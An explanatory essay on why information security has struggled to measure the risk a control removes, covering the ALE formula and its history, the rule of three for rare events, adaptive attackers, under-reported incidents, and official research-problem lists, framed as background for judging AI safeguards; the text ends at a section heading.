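# How information security has tried to measure the risk a control removes, and what that means for AI safeguards

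## What it means to say that a control reduces risk

Information security is the work of protecting information, and the computers and networks that hold it, against theft, tampering and loss of access. Organisations buy many protections, such as login checks, malware scanners, backups and staff training. For about fifty years, the people who run and study these protections have tried to quantify how much each one reduces risk, and they have mostly failed. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem. They install safeguards such as filters, access limits and isolation from the internet, and would like to be able to claim that these make a catastrophe less likely. This section explains what they would have to measure to support that claim.

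### Five terms and a subtraction

Suppose a dental clinic keeps its patient records on a server. The records are an asset, meaning something the clinic would pay to keep safe. A threat is anyone or anything that could harm them. ProtectUK, a British police advice service, defines a threat as an individual, group or circumstance that could cause an incident, which includes both a criminal gang and a burst pipe. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* more broadly in its glossary, to include weak procedures such as reading out passwords over the phone. An incident is the harmful event itself, such as a ransomware attack in which a gang gets in through the flaw, scrambles the records and demands payment to restore them. A control is any measure meant to make incidents rarer or less harmful. NIST's shorter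 definition is a "measure that is modifying risk".

The standard references define risk as a combination of how often losses occur and how large they are. NIST's entry for *risk* makes it a function of likelihood and adverse impact. *Risk Management Governance*, part of the security reference work CyBOK, combines likelihood with severity. The FAIR Institute's *Extending FAIR* multiplies the frequency of loss events by their probable size.

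Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the clinic can expect one ransomware incident every ten years, at $200,000 each. Its risk is 0.1 × $200,000, or $20,000 a year on average. Backups kept offline do nothing to the frequency but cut the cost of an incident to $50,000, which brings the risk down to $5,000 a year. A second login step does nothing to the cost but halves the frequency, which brings the risk down to $10,000. Control effectiveness is the difference between the risk without the control and the risk with it:

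effectiveness = (frequency × average loss, without the control) − (frequency × average loss, with it)

So on their own, the backups would reduce the risk by $15,000 a year and the login step by $10,000. If the clinic installs both, the risk falls by $17,500 rather than $25,000, because each control leaves less for the other to prevent. A control's effectiveness therefore depends on what else the organisation has in place and on who is attacking it.

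The clinic can't observe both terms of the subtraction, because in any given year it either has the backups or it doesn't. Official usage partly avoids this problem by defining effectiveness differently. NIST's entry for *Security Control Effectiveness* refers to how correctly an organisation has implemented its controls and how well its security plan meets its needs, given the risk it is willing to tolerate. An auditor can check most of that quickly, but a control could fully meet this definition without anyone having asked whether incidents became rarer.

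### Proxy measures and outcome measures

People usually use a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for risk, such as the share of the clinic's staff who have finished a security course. An outcome measure is a count or cost of real incidents, such as the money the clinic lost to fraud last year.

Scott (2025), in *Counting the Costs*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, draws much the same line between "attributes" of the digital world and the harms that result from them, and observes that the vast majority of available metrics measure attributes. One example is the use-after-free error, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given up. These errors made up about half of the memory-related flaws that Microsoft patched in 2015 and about 15% in 2022. Microsoft had worked to remove them, but almost every other kind of memory flaw became more common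 over the same years. The figures also cover flaws that people discovered, not flaws that attackers used, so they don't show whether attackers had to make a difficult change of method or had never relied much on use-after-free errors.

Proxies can be useful, and engineers rely on them all the time. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) contrasts security, which has few reliable and repeatable predictive metrics, with the tensile strength of a rope, which an engineer can predict from a model and confirm by direct testing. The rope test is informative because engineers know how a load in the laboratory relates to a load on a crane, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how course completions relate to fraud. Even a yes-or-no record of whether a firm has a given control is a weak proxy for the risk it removes. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*,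 reviewed 18 studies that link controls to real incidents and concluded that results depend more on how a firm implements a control than on whether it has one.

Scott's remedy is to count harms, because a count does not depend on an untested theory about which attributes matter. That seems right, but even a good count would show only how much damage occurred, which is far from enough to show that a control reduced it.

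### The missing comparison

Police forces and intelligence agencies sometimes act directly against attackers, seizing a ransomware gang's servers or arresting its members. The United States stepped up these operations after its 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for them. Microsoft's measurements then appeared to show ransomware attacks nearly tripling. Scott points out that attacks might have quadrupled without the operations. The gangs may also have bought new servers and moved on to victims with weaker defences, so that the operations had no net effect, or the operations may have prevented some attacks but cost more than the damage they avoided. The rise in attacks is consistent with all of these explanations, and telling them apart would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the operations, which nobody can observe.

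Comparing an organisation's risk before and after it adopts a control is a poor way to measure the control's effect when the background risk is changing. *IRIS 2025* (2025), an analysis of public incident records by the research firm Cyentia Institute, puts the yearly probability that a given organisation suffers an incident at almost four times its 2008 level. If a firm whose risk followed this average had adopted a control in 2008 that halved its chance of an incident, its yearly chance today would still be about twice what it was before the control, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the control had failed.

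The other substitute is to compare firms that have the control with firms that lack it. The two groups also differ in other ways that affect how often attackers breach them, which can confound the comparison. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* that simple correlations of this kind can give spurious results.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike floods, attackers look for weak points in a new defense. Adaptation means that they change their method or their target in response to a control.

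European payments are an unusually well-documented case. Since 2020, the law in the European Economic Area has required "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, which means customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, credits the rule with helping to reduce fraud. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law does not require the check, though these payments surely differ in other ways too, so the check does not explain the whole difference. Meanwhile, fraudsters turned to persuading customers to make the payment themselves. The check works as intended in these scams but does not stop them, because the real customer logs in and sends the money. According to Payment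 Expert (2025), a trade publication, such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, and its share had risen sharply in a year.

The check appears to be very effective against the fraud it was designed to stop, but its effect on fraud as a whole is much harder to judge. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while fraud stayed near 0.002% of the value of all payments. Presumably some of the scams are committed by criminals whom the check pushed out of card fraud, and others would have happened anyway. An evaluator who counts only the kind of fraud the check blocks will overstate what it achieved by the amount of fraud that moved elsewhere.

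Adaptation also undermines tests that use a representative sample of possible attacks. Woods and Seymour note that attackers use only around 5% of known software vulnerabilities, choosing those that offer a good return on effort. A control that handles 95 out of 100 randomly chosen vulnerabilities could, in the worst case, miss the five that attackers use. For Woods and Seymour, effectiveness only makes sense relative to a particular threat profile, or type of attacker, so a result measured against amateurs does not transfer to a foreign intelligence service.

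### Incidents that nobody counts

Unlike a stolen car, a copied file is still there, so its owner may never learn of the theft. In March 2020 attackers slipped malicious code into updates of Orion, a network-management program sold by SolarWinds, and used it to gather intelligence from the program's users. The campaign came to light in December. For about nine months, as Scott notes, no missing data alerted the defenders, and an outcome measure taken that summer would have missed the campaign.

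Long delays of this kind are not typical among detected intrusions. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median intruder in its 2025 investigations had gone unnoticed for 14 days. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

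Victims who know they have been attacked often don't report it. The FBI had a rare chance to measure how often when its agents secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, in late July 2022. Hive targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the Department of Justice (2023). The agents could compare the gang's list of victims with the complaints that reached law enforcement, and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only 20% of the victims had reported the attack. Axios, in *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), adds that former officials thought this was high. Victims fear lawsuits, leaks by the attackers, and giving investigators free access to their network.

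Because so much harm goes unseen, estimates of the total vary enormously. For 2022, Scott found that the International Monetary Fund put reported losses at about $5 billion worldwide, while the FBI gave a figure of $10.3 billion for the United States alone and the firm Cybersecurity Ventures gave $6.9 trillion worldwide. The sources also disagree about what counts as an incident. Judging a control is harder still because some controls directly change how many incidents are counted. A clinic that installs good monitoring software will probably record more incidents the following year because it will detect ones it would have missed before.

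### Rare events and the rule of three

Even if every incident were known and attackers never changed their behaviour, serious incidents would still be rare for any single organisation, so a few years without one would be weak evidence of safety.

Statisticians can say how weak. Call one firm observed for one year a firm-year, and let p be the chance of an incident in any one of them. If firm-years are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

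(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and the bound comes out as p ≈ 3/n.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. The true risk could still be as high as 3%. The shortcut is accurate only with about 30 or more observations. For a firm with ten clean years, it gives an upper limit of 30% and the exact equation gives 26%, so the firm has learned very little about its risk either way.

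Showing that the yearly rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 firm-years without an incident, such as 300 firms observed for one year or 30 firms for ten. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000, and below one in ten thousand takes 30,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume that no incident occurs. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, the chance of no incident in 300 firm-years is only about 22%. After a single incident, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/n, and showing a rate below 1% takes about 470 firm-years instead of 300.

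The 1% figure is an upper bound, and the actual rate may be lower. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best single estimate after zero events, which for 300 firm-years is 0.13%. They also object that the upper bound requires too much data before anyone can call a new procedure an improvement. That objection is fair for a hospital choosing between two routines, but where one failure would be a disaster, the upper bound is the relevant number.

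The derivation assumes that every firm-year has the same p, that firm-years are independent of one another, and that every incident is counted. An adaptive attacker can break each of these assumptions.

The assumption of a constant rate fails once an attacker finds a way round the control, because p then jumps. The earlier firm-years with a clean record cover only attackers who had not yet found a way round it, so they provide no evidence about the new value of p. *Cyber Hard Problems*, a National Academies report, refers to the "non-stochastic nature of cyber risk", meaning that incidents result from somebody's decisions and not from a random process like the throw of a die.

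Firms also differ in their risk, because attackers choose among them. Cyentia Institute finds that the largest corporations suffer incidents at 620 times the rate of smaller businesses, relative to their numbers. A bank therefore can't conclude that its own risk is low because dental clinics have gone a combined 300 years without an incident. In its summary of the study, Cyentia Institute warns that industry-wide averages can misstate many organisations' exposure.

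Losses at different firms are not independent, because attackers can reuse their methods. A gang that learns to defeat a login product at one firm can try the same method that week at every other firm that uses the product. The resulting losses are correlated because they share a cause, so data from 300 firms that use the same product may be closer to one observation than to 300.

Attackers who take care to stay hidden can cause incidents to go unrecorded, so a count of zero may not mean that none occurred. If only one incident in five is recorded, as with reports from Hive's victims, zero recorded incidents in n firm-years puts an upper bound of 15/n on the true rate. The bound from 300 firm-years is then 5%, rather than the 1% it would be if every incident were recorded.

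Dan Geer, a security researcher whom Scott cites, gives an example of how little a period without attacks can show. Malicious software that circulated in 2001 could, with fairly trivial changes, have blocked emergency telephone calls across the United States. Nobody made the changes, which Geer attributes to dumb luck. He denies that each further day without such an attack makes one less likely. This is consistent with the rule of three, under which days without an attack lower the upper limit on an estimate of a fixed rate but don't change the rate itself, and attackers determine whether that rate stays fixed.

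## Annualized loss expectancy: the first formula and its decline

Despite these obstacles, people estimated what controls were worth in money. The first widely used formula was annualized loss expectancy (ALE), which multiplies the expected yearly frequency of each kind of harmful event by its cost, then adds up the results. A control is worth the amount by which it lowers the ALE, minus its own yearly cost. US government agencies adopted this method in the 1970s. Security textbooks still teach it, although practitioners have criticized it almost from the start.

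### From a workshop to a federal guideline

In 1972 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) and the Association for Computing Machinery held a workshop on controlling access to computers. One of its five working groups dealt with measurement. According to Boise State University's *Module 1*, the opening chapter of a 2024 textbook, the group drew on the ideas of one of its members, the IBM engineer Robert Courtney. Courtney identified six risks, because someone could destroy, disclose or modify data, either by accident or on purpose. An assessor would estimate the probability and cost of each. The group's organiser expected experience to yield actuarial tables for such risks, which would make it simple to weigh costs against benefits. The group also warned that no single figure could measure security, and that if one way in became harder, an intruder would try another.

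Two years later, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) included the calculation in a handbook for federal agencies that was mostly about fires, floods and equipment failures. One example covers power cuts that delay work by one hour, four hours, eight hours or a day. Their yearly probabilities are 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09, and the losses are $3,000, $21,000, $67,000 and $260,000. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives an ALE of $38,860. The Bureau considered power cuts relatively easy to quantify, but admitted it had no easy way to estimate the probability of human acts.

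In *Security risk assessment in electronic data processing systems* (1977), Courtney justified the method by reasoning that the benefit of a security measure is the risk it removes, so the risk must be quantified before the benefit can be compared with the cost. In *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, published the same year, Reed gave agencies an interim procedure and asked them to report any difficulties.

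In July 1978 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, began requiring them to analyse their computer risks. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), or FIPS 65 for short, offered them a way to do it and credited the procedure to Courtney. Soo Hoo, in *How Much Is Enough?*, writes the formula in full:

ALE = I(O₁)F₁ + I(O₂)F₂ + … + I(Oₙ)Fₙ

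Here O₁ to Oₙ are the harmful outcomes, I(O) is the impact of an outcome in dollars, and F is the number of times a year it happens. The Bureau had used both the name and the method in 1974, though Soo Hoo treats ALE as an invention of the 1979 guideline.

### Estimates in powers of ten

The Bureau knew that agencies could not supply exact figures, so it asked them to choose from two scales on which each step is about ten times the one before.

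| Index | Impact | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | once in 300 years |
| 2 | $100 | once in 30 years |
| 3 | $1,000 | once in 3 years |
| 4 | $10,000 | once in 100 days |
| 5 | $100,000 | once in 10 days |
| 6 | $1 million | once a day |
| 7 | $10 million | 10 times a day |
| 8 | $100 million | 100 times a day |

If i is the index for impact and f the index for frequency, the impact is 10ⁱ dollars and the yearly frequency is roughly 10^(f−3)/3. The product is

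ALE = 10^(i+f−3)/3

An event that costs $10,000 and happens once in three years has i = 4 and f = 3, so its ALE is 10⁴/3, which the Bureau rounded to $3,000. The Bureau argued that this was accurate enough for most purposes, since putting the damage at $110,000 rather than $145,000 would make no significant difference.

For events that had never happened, the Bureau recommended common sense. Its example is a payment system in which between a hundred and a thousand people know how to redirect a cheque to another address without being caught. Fraud seems likely to happen more often than once in 30 years but less often than once in ten days, which leaves two choices on the scale. If only one or two hundred people know the method, the team should pick once in three years. If nearly a thousand know it, or managers tolerate some dishonesty, the team should pick once in 100 days. This choice rests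 on an impression of how honest the staff are, and it changes the ALE by a factor of ten.

### What a control is worth

Once a team had its estimates, it compared the cost of each control with the fall in ALE that it expected. The National Bureau of Standards illustrates this with an unnamed measure A that works against several threats at once:

| Threat | Fall in ALE | Added yearly cost | Net value |
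|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| Second | $10,000 | none | $10,000 |
| Third | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $34,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 |

Extending A to a fourth threat would cost another $5,000 and prevent only $2,000 of losses, so the agency should stop at three. An alternative measure, B, costs $17,000 and has a net value of $25,000. An agency that already has B would gain only $6,000 by spending $10,000 more on A, because the two measures largely prevent the same losses.

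The bookkeeping is sound and handles overlapping controls sensibly. But the figures in the "fall in ALE" column are control effectiveness, which is what the agency wants to know, and the method has no way of producing them. The Bureau told teams to estimate the risk as if they had no existing protections, then estimate how much each protection would reduce it, so both terms of the subtraction were guesses. The scales were also too coarse. A control that halves the frequency of an event may well leave it at the same step, in which case the ALE does not change. The Bureau allowed teams to refine their figures at this stage but had no better data to offer them.

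### Two firms with the same ALE

In the Bureau's table, a firm that loses $1,000 every ten days, perhaps to petty fraud, has an ALE of $30,000. So does a firm that expects a single $10 million loss once in 300 years.

The firm with the petty fraud can treat its losses as a running cost, like electricity. If incidents arrive at random and independently, the standard deviation of its yearly total is about $6,000, so one year looks much like the next. The other firm's standard deviation is about $580,000. It will lose nothing in nearly every year, but over 30 years it has about a one in ten chance of losing $10 million, which would put it out of business if it had only $2 million in reserve.

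Based on ALE alone, each firm should pay at most about $30,000 a year to eliminate its risk. The firm facing ruin could reasonably pay more, just as households pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires. Soo Hoo considers the formula's primary drawback to be that it cannot distinguish frequent small losses, which may be tolerable, from rare ones that may be catastrophic. In one case from the 1974 handbook, a fire that destroys the whole computer centre would cost about $6.7 million, but at a probability of 0.0005 a year it adds only $3,342 to the ALE. A minor fire costing $97,000 adds $9,700, so a manager who ranked the two by ALE would deal with the minor fire first.

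The firm with the petty fraud can also check its estimate more easily, because it will have more than 30 incidents to count within a year. By the rule of three, the other firm would need about 900 firm-years without an incident to show that its rate is below once in 300 years.

### Why practitioners lost faith in it

One complaint was the amount of work. In a study for the US Navy, *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies*, Morse (1980) explains that a team using FIPS 65 had to consider four kinds of harm (modification, destruction, disclosure and loss of service) for every pairing of an asset with a threat. With 500 data files and 20 threats, that makes 40,000 combinations, each needing a frequency and a cost. Teams could shorten the job by grouping files by the application that used them, as the Bureau advised. Even so, Morse thought that good results would take highly skilled experts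 a considerable time, and that different teams were unlikely to produce comparable results. An Air Force method left less to judgement, but Morse estimated that it took four to six months of mostly skilled labour for each facility. Morse's employer had designed a competing method for the Navy and so had an interest in finding fault, but the Bureau itself called the file-by-file work tedious.

Developers kept refining such models through the 1980s. In 1988 they held a Computer Security Risk Management Model Builders Workshop, and Soo Hoo cites its proceedings for several methods that use ALE. Soo Hoo's longer report, also called *How Much Is Enough?*, describes this first generation of modellers as trapped in endless assessment, disagreement and gridlock.

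Improving the models could not supply the missing data. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they have decades of records, but nobody had comparable records of how often a skilled intruder would attack a particular office. In Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), a review of Andrew Jaquith's book on security metrics, the reviewer recalls learning ALE for a professional exam and concluding that people were making up the numbers. A co-author of *The New School of Information Security* likewise wrote, in a comment on Schneier's *ANSI Cyberrisk Calculation Guide* (2008), that formulas derived from ALE relied on something between no data and awful data for both the probability and the size of a loss.

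Jaquith (2007) observed that trucking companies can count freight cost per mile and banks can estimate how much they might lose in a day, while security had no agreed measures. Jaquith's main objection to ALE was that "nobody has a handle on the asset valuation part of the equation", as quoted in Austin's review of *Security Metrics* (2007). Jaquith proposed that firms stop trying to value the assets they protect and instead track things a security team can count, such as how many critical systems comply with the firm's own rules. Such counts are reliable, but they are proxies and do not measure the firm's risk itself.

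The valuation problem is worse for information than for objects. *FireStarter* (Rich, 2010), a post on the blog of the security research firm Securosis, illustrates this with burglaries. The owner of a stolen television knows what a new one costs. Family photographs have no replacement cost, and if a burglar could copy the television and leave the original in place, the owner would struggle to name any loss. Rich proposed testing loss models by checking whether the loss predicted before an incident roughly equals the firm's actual loss, but had never seen a model pass this test for information assets. One commenter replied that estimates had fitted well in a couple of incidents at a former employer, but could not share the details.

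Without such a check, an ALE could look far more precise than it was. In its 1974 handbook, the National Bureau of Standards estimated fraud through three programs that pay out money. It assumed that a thief could take 1% of a payment run and would tamper with no more than one program change in ten, and calculated an expected loss of $155,000 a year. It then said this might seem improbable and suggested that further rounds of analysis might lower the figure to $20,000. No new data entered the calculation between the two figures. Boise State University quotes a 2008 international standard, ISO/IEC 27005, as warning that numbers without auditable data behind them create an "illusion of worth and accuracy".

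By then NIST had long since withdrawn FIPS 65, on 25 August 1995 according to its *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016). NIST withdrew several other ageing guidelines the same day, including one on choosing data entry equipment, so the withdrawal does not show that NIST had rejected ALE. The problem the formula was meant to solve remained open, and in 2003 US computing researchers set a ten-year goal of measuring information risk as well as financial firms measure financial risk.

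### Two attempts to do better

Soo Hoo tried to repair the method while keeping it quantitative. He used decision analysis, a technique from business schools that separates a problem into the available choices, the uncertainties and the value the organisation puts on each outcome. The analyst enters a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, starts with a very simple model, and adds detail only where it might change the decision. The analyst therefore doesn't need to list every asset, and a rare disaster still appears as a separate outcome.

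It still needs data, though. Soo Hoo ran the model on public reports of computer crime and found that only the cheapest additional safeguards were worth buying. Soo Hoo called this conclusion "very weak", because many security experts believed that the reports understated the crime's extent and cost. The caution was justified. If victims report only one incident in five, as the FBI estimated for the Hive gang, a control that appears to save $4,000 a year actually saves $20,000. At a price of $10,000, it would be worth buying but would appear to lose money.

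In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, took the expected loss as given and asked how much a firm should spend on reducing it. They concluded that, under certain conditions, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the dental clinic, with an ALE of $20,000, the limit would be about $7,400 a year.

The result depends on a curve that relates spending to the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, and derived the ceiling for two families of curves. In one of these, every extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left. Let E be the expected loss with no spending, z the amount spent, and k a number that describes how well money reduces the risk. The firm wants to minimise its total cost:

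z + E × e^(−kz)

It should go on spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when kE × e^(−kz) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by E gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

z/E = ln(kE)/(kE)

This share is largest when kE equals e, where it is 1/e.

The ceiling is the same for every value of k, but to use the rule a firm still has to know the shape of the curve, meaning how the effectiveness of its controls changes with spending. Suppose a protection that costs the clinic $15,000 a year removes the whole risk, and anything cheaper does nothing. The clinic should then buy it, spending 75% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb chose their curves because they were plausible and easy to work with, and nobody had measured the real one. The rule also takes E from the same estimates that had discredited ALE, and it assumes a firm that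 cares only about its average loss, so it gives no extra weight to ruin.

### The case for rough numbers

Defenders of ALE reply that a manager has to decide somehow, and that a rough number is better than none. Patrick Florer, who had spent 17 years in medical outcomes research, made this argument in the comments on Rich's post. He wrote that someone driving from Dallas to Austin needs only enough information to choose the right motorway and head south, and that a risk estimate similarly has to reduce uncertainty enough for a better decision. He added that doctors and engineers don't have perfect data either.

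This defence holds for some decisions. Suppose a team estimates that a control will lower its ALE by $15,000, and trusts the figure to within a factor of three, so the true reduction is between $5,000 and $45,000. If the control costs $2,000 a year, the firm should buy it, since even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. If it costs $12,000, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the control is worth buying. Even Rich accepts ALE for laptop theft and missing stock, where losses are frequent and replacement prices are known. The defence is weakest for rare disasters, because an estimate of their frequency could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and too few incidents occur to correct it.

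Another defence is that risk analysis can be useful even if its numbers are wrong. The Bureau argued in 1974 that disciplined thinking about risk would be "ample reward" for the effort. In its fraud example, the exercise drew attention to a program that paid out relatively little money but changed so often that a thief would have many chances to tamper with it. *Measuring Risk* (2015), a study of the disputes of the 1970s and 1980s by Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, likewise finds that risk analysis was valuable mainly for what organisations learned by doing it. Regulators had valued it for its appearance of objectivity and control, and many organisations were tempted to complete the paperwork without learning anything. Such learning is a benefit, but it does not justify an agency in claiming that a control removed a particular amount of risk.

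ALE survives mainly in teaching. A Palo Alto Networks reviewer found it in nearly every preparation book for the CISSP, a widely held professional certificate. A Boise State University textbook also still teaches it. ALE's best-known successor, FAIR, keeps the multiplication but uses ranges instead of single numbers.

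## Official lists that name security measurement as an unsolved research problem

Two years after NIST withdrew its guideline on ALE, the US agencies that fund security research began compiling a list of their hardest problems. The list included security measurement, and so did a comparable list in 2025.

The agencies worked through the INFOSEC Research Council, an informal group whose members included the CIA, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy. Sources differ slightly on when the members wrote their first list. The council's *Hard Problem List* (2005), which replaced the first list, gives 1997 for the writing and 1999 for the release of a draft. *Infosec Research Council Hard Problems List* (Maughan, 2006), a set of slides from the Department of Homeland Security, gives 1997 and 1998 for the writing, after several government workshops. The first list had twelve entries,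 nine on functions such as detecting intruders and three on design. The twelfth was "Metrics for Security".

### The goal of matching finance within ten years

In November 2003 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, invited about 50 people to Virginia to choose problems that deserved sustained work. CRA's *Grand Research Challenges in Information Security & Assurance* lists the four they chose. One was to eliminate epidemics of viruses, worms and spam within ten years. Another was to make the quantitative management of information risk at least as good as that of financial risk in the same period.

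The INFOSEC Research Council endorsed the financial goal in 2005, when it rewrote its own list of problems. The eighth and last was "enterprise-level security metrics", which cover a whole organisation rather than one program or machine. The Council admired finance because financial managers have standard measures of debt, liquidity and profit, and models that relate the risk of an investment to its return. Security managers could not answer much simpler questions, such as how secure their organisation was, whether it had improved over the past year, or what difference a new tool would make. The last of these is the question of control effectiveness. Scott traces similar questions to a 2003 article by Dan Geer, Soo Hoo and Jaquith.

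The Council qualified its endorsement by warning that financial models deal with quantities that vary more or less smoothly, whereas changing a single bit can make an extremely secure program completely insecure. It also thought it meaningless to call a system 99% secure, because one published attack method could instantly reduce that figure to zero.

Most of the other obstacles it described came from how people behave. Attackers move from well-protected targets to poorly protected ones, and firms keep their incidents to themselves. The most lucrative targets buy the most defences but may still suffer more attacks than their peers, so defences can appear to attract attacks. These firms also tend to have the best detectors. Suppose a bank suffers 100 intrusions a year and notices 20. After spending heavily on security, it suffers 60 and notices 45. Its records show intrusions more than doubling,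 although the true number fell by 40%. The Council added that a metric can do damage, because developers design systems to score well on it and evaluators ignore flaws it leaves out.

### Two documents from 2009

In *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, a report for NIST, Jansen (2009) judged that four major schemes for evaluating security had each achieved only limited success. They included the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computers and the international Common Criteria, under which laboratories assess products against stated requirements.

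The usual measures had two main weaknesses. They relied on an evaluator's judgement, often converted into a number such as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Such numbers show only order, so their average has no clear meaning. Many of the measures were also lagging indicators, which describe conditions that may already have changed. For instance, a favourable evaluation of a product becomes less reliable as researchers discover attacks that nobody had imagined at the time of the evaluation. Even a simple count can be hard to interpret. If a scanner catches more viruses this month, there may be more viruses, the scanner may have improved, or another defence that used to stop them may have failed.

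Jansen also explained why success with small components had not carried over to large systems. An engineer can easily determine the strength of a concrete block, but the strength of a wall also depends on the mortar, the height and the design. Similarly, two individually secure systems can become insecure when connected. Jansen compared a general solution to this problem of composition to the philosopher's stone.

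The report proposed five directions for research:

- formal models detailed enough to describe systems in actual use
- collections of historical data on software and its flaws
- artificial intelligence to replace some of the evaluators' judgement
- tests of the finished software, to supplement reviews of its design
- components designed from the start to be measurable

Cryptography came closest to the last of these, because researchers can sometimes, under certain assumptions, calculate the minimum effort needed to break a cipher. Jansen expected no quick results and thought some parts of the problem would probably never be solved.

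The Department of Homeland Security's *A Roadmap for Cybersecurity Research* (November 2009) placed enterprise-level metrics second among eleven problems. It took eight of the eleven from the 2005 list and repeated many of the Council's questions about metrics almost word for word. Some contributors were also the same, including Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, who helped to organise the 2003 conference, reviewed the 2005 list and worked on the 2009 roadmap. The agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view.

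The Department also explained that security is hard to measure because metrics typically try to measure an absence. A system is secure if it has no unknown flaws, or if no attacker can use them, and an evaluator can't directly observe either condition. The Department considered defining security as the probability that a system under attack will meet its objectives for a given time in a given environment, but found the likely accuracy of any such estimate "extremely questionable". It suggested watching the market for attack methods. If the price of breaking into a widely used server rises, the server may have become more secure, but the price could also rise because a successful break-in has become more valuable.

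### What became of the benchmark

Both documents treated finance as a model for measuring risk, although it looked much less convincing by the time they appeared. Banks and rating agencies had badly underestimated how many American mortgages could fail together, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Jansen described finance as having proven quantitative methods, but added that they need realistic assumptions and inputs. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that most fields of this kind had proven ways to determine risk, and recommended looking at models for pricing shares and options.

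The Department's chapter on metrics lists the 2003 conference report among its references but does not repeat the report's ten-year deadline. Instead, it sets data good enough for insurers to price security risks as a long-term "stretch objective". The deadline passed in 2013 with the 2003 goal unmet. According to Scott, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, told government auditors in 2024 that measures of outcomes "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

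Finance still had one large advantage after 2008. Its accounts record losses in money, so a bad model's failure eventually becomes obvious. A bad model of information risk can stay in use for decades because nobody has a reliable count of losses to compare it with.

### Narrower aims in 2012 and 2025

*Science of Security Hard Problems* (Nicol, Sanders and colleagues, 2012) set out five problems for three university research centres funded by the National Security Agency. The third was to find metrics that can predict or confirm that a given system keeps given security properties in a given context. This is narrower than measuring how secure an organisation is, and it allows for the possibility that a control may stop one type of attacker but not another.

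Even this was difficult, partly because the relevant events are rare. In open-source software, only about 0.05% to 5% of reported problems seemed to concern security, and only about 0.05% to 2% of those seemed to cause failures in use. At those rates, 100,000 reported problems would include at most about 100 security flaws that had caused a failure, and possibly none. Researchers therefore have few cases from which to learn what predicts a failure.

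Evidence about prevention was even scarcer. Software engineers had decades of data on which practices prevent accidental faults, but Nicol and colleagues found essentially none on which practices prevent software vulnerabilities. The attack surface, one of Jansen's promising examples, had also made little progress. It measures the ways into a system, taking account of the damage an attacker could do and the effort required. Nicol and colleagues reported that models using this and similar metrics correlated only weakly with vulnerabilities.

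The National Academies put "risk assessment and trust" first on their 2025 list. The list repeats three obstacles from the earlier ones: attackers who adapt, information that is hard to obtain, and the difficulty of judging a whole system from its parts. It covers the relationship between buyers and vendors more fully than the earlier lists did. Vendors may refuse to show how a product works, and their licences usually disclaim liability and sometimes forbid customers to assess the product. Two firms may depend on the same component deep in their supply chains without knowing it, which exposes them to correlated losses that neither can foresee. Using AI within systems makes them even harder to assess.

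The National Academies also observe that speed and uptime are easy to measure and can draw attention away from security. In their closing chapter, they add that incentives are hard to design without good measures, so vendors have little reason to spend money on security that customers cannot see. The National Academies favour open inspection of particular properties, backed by evidence, over tests of sealed products or audits of how the vendor works. They mention actuarial risk mainly to explain how cyber risk differs from it, and do not present finance as a model. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, had hoped in 2009 for actuarial-quality data.

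### Verendel's survey of 90 papers

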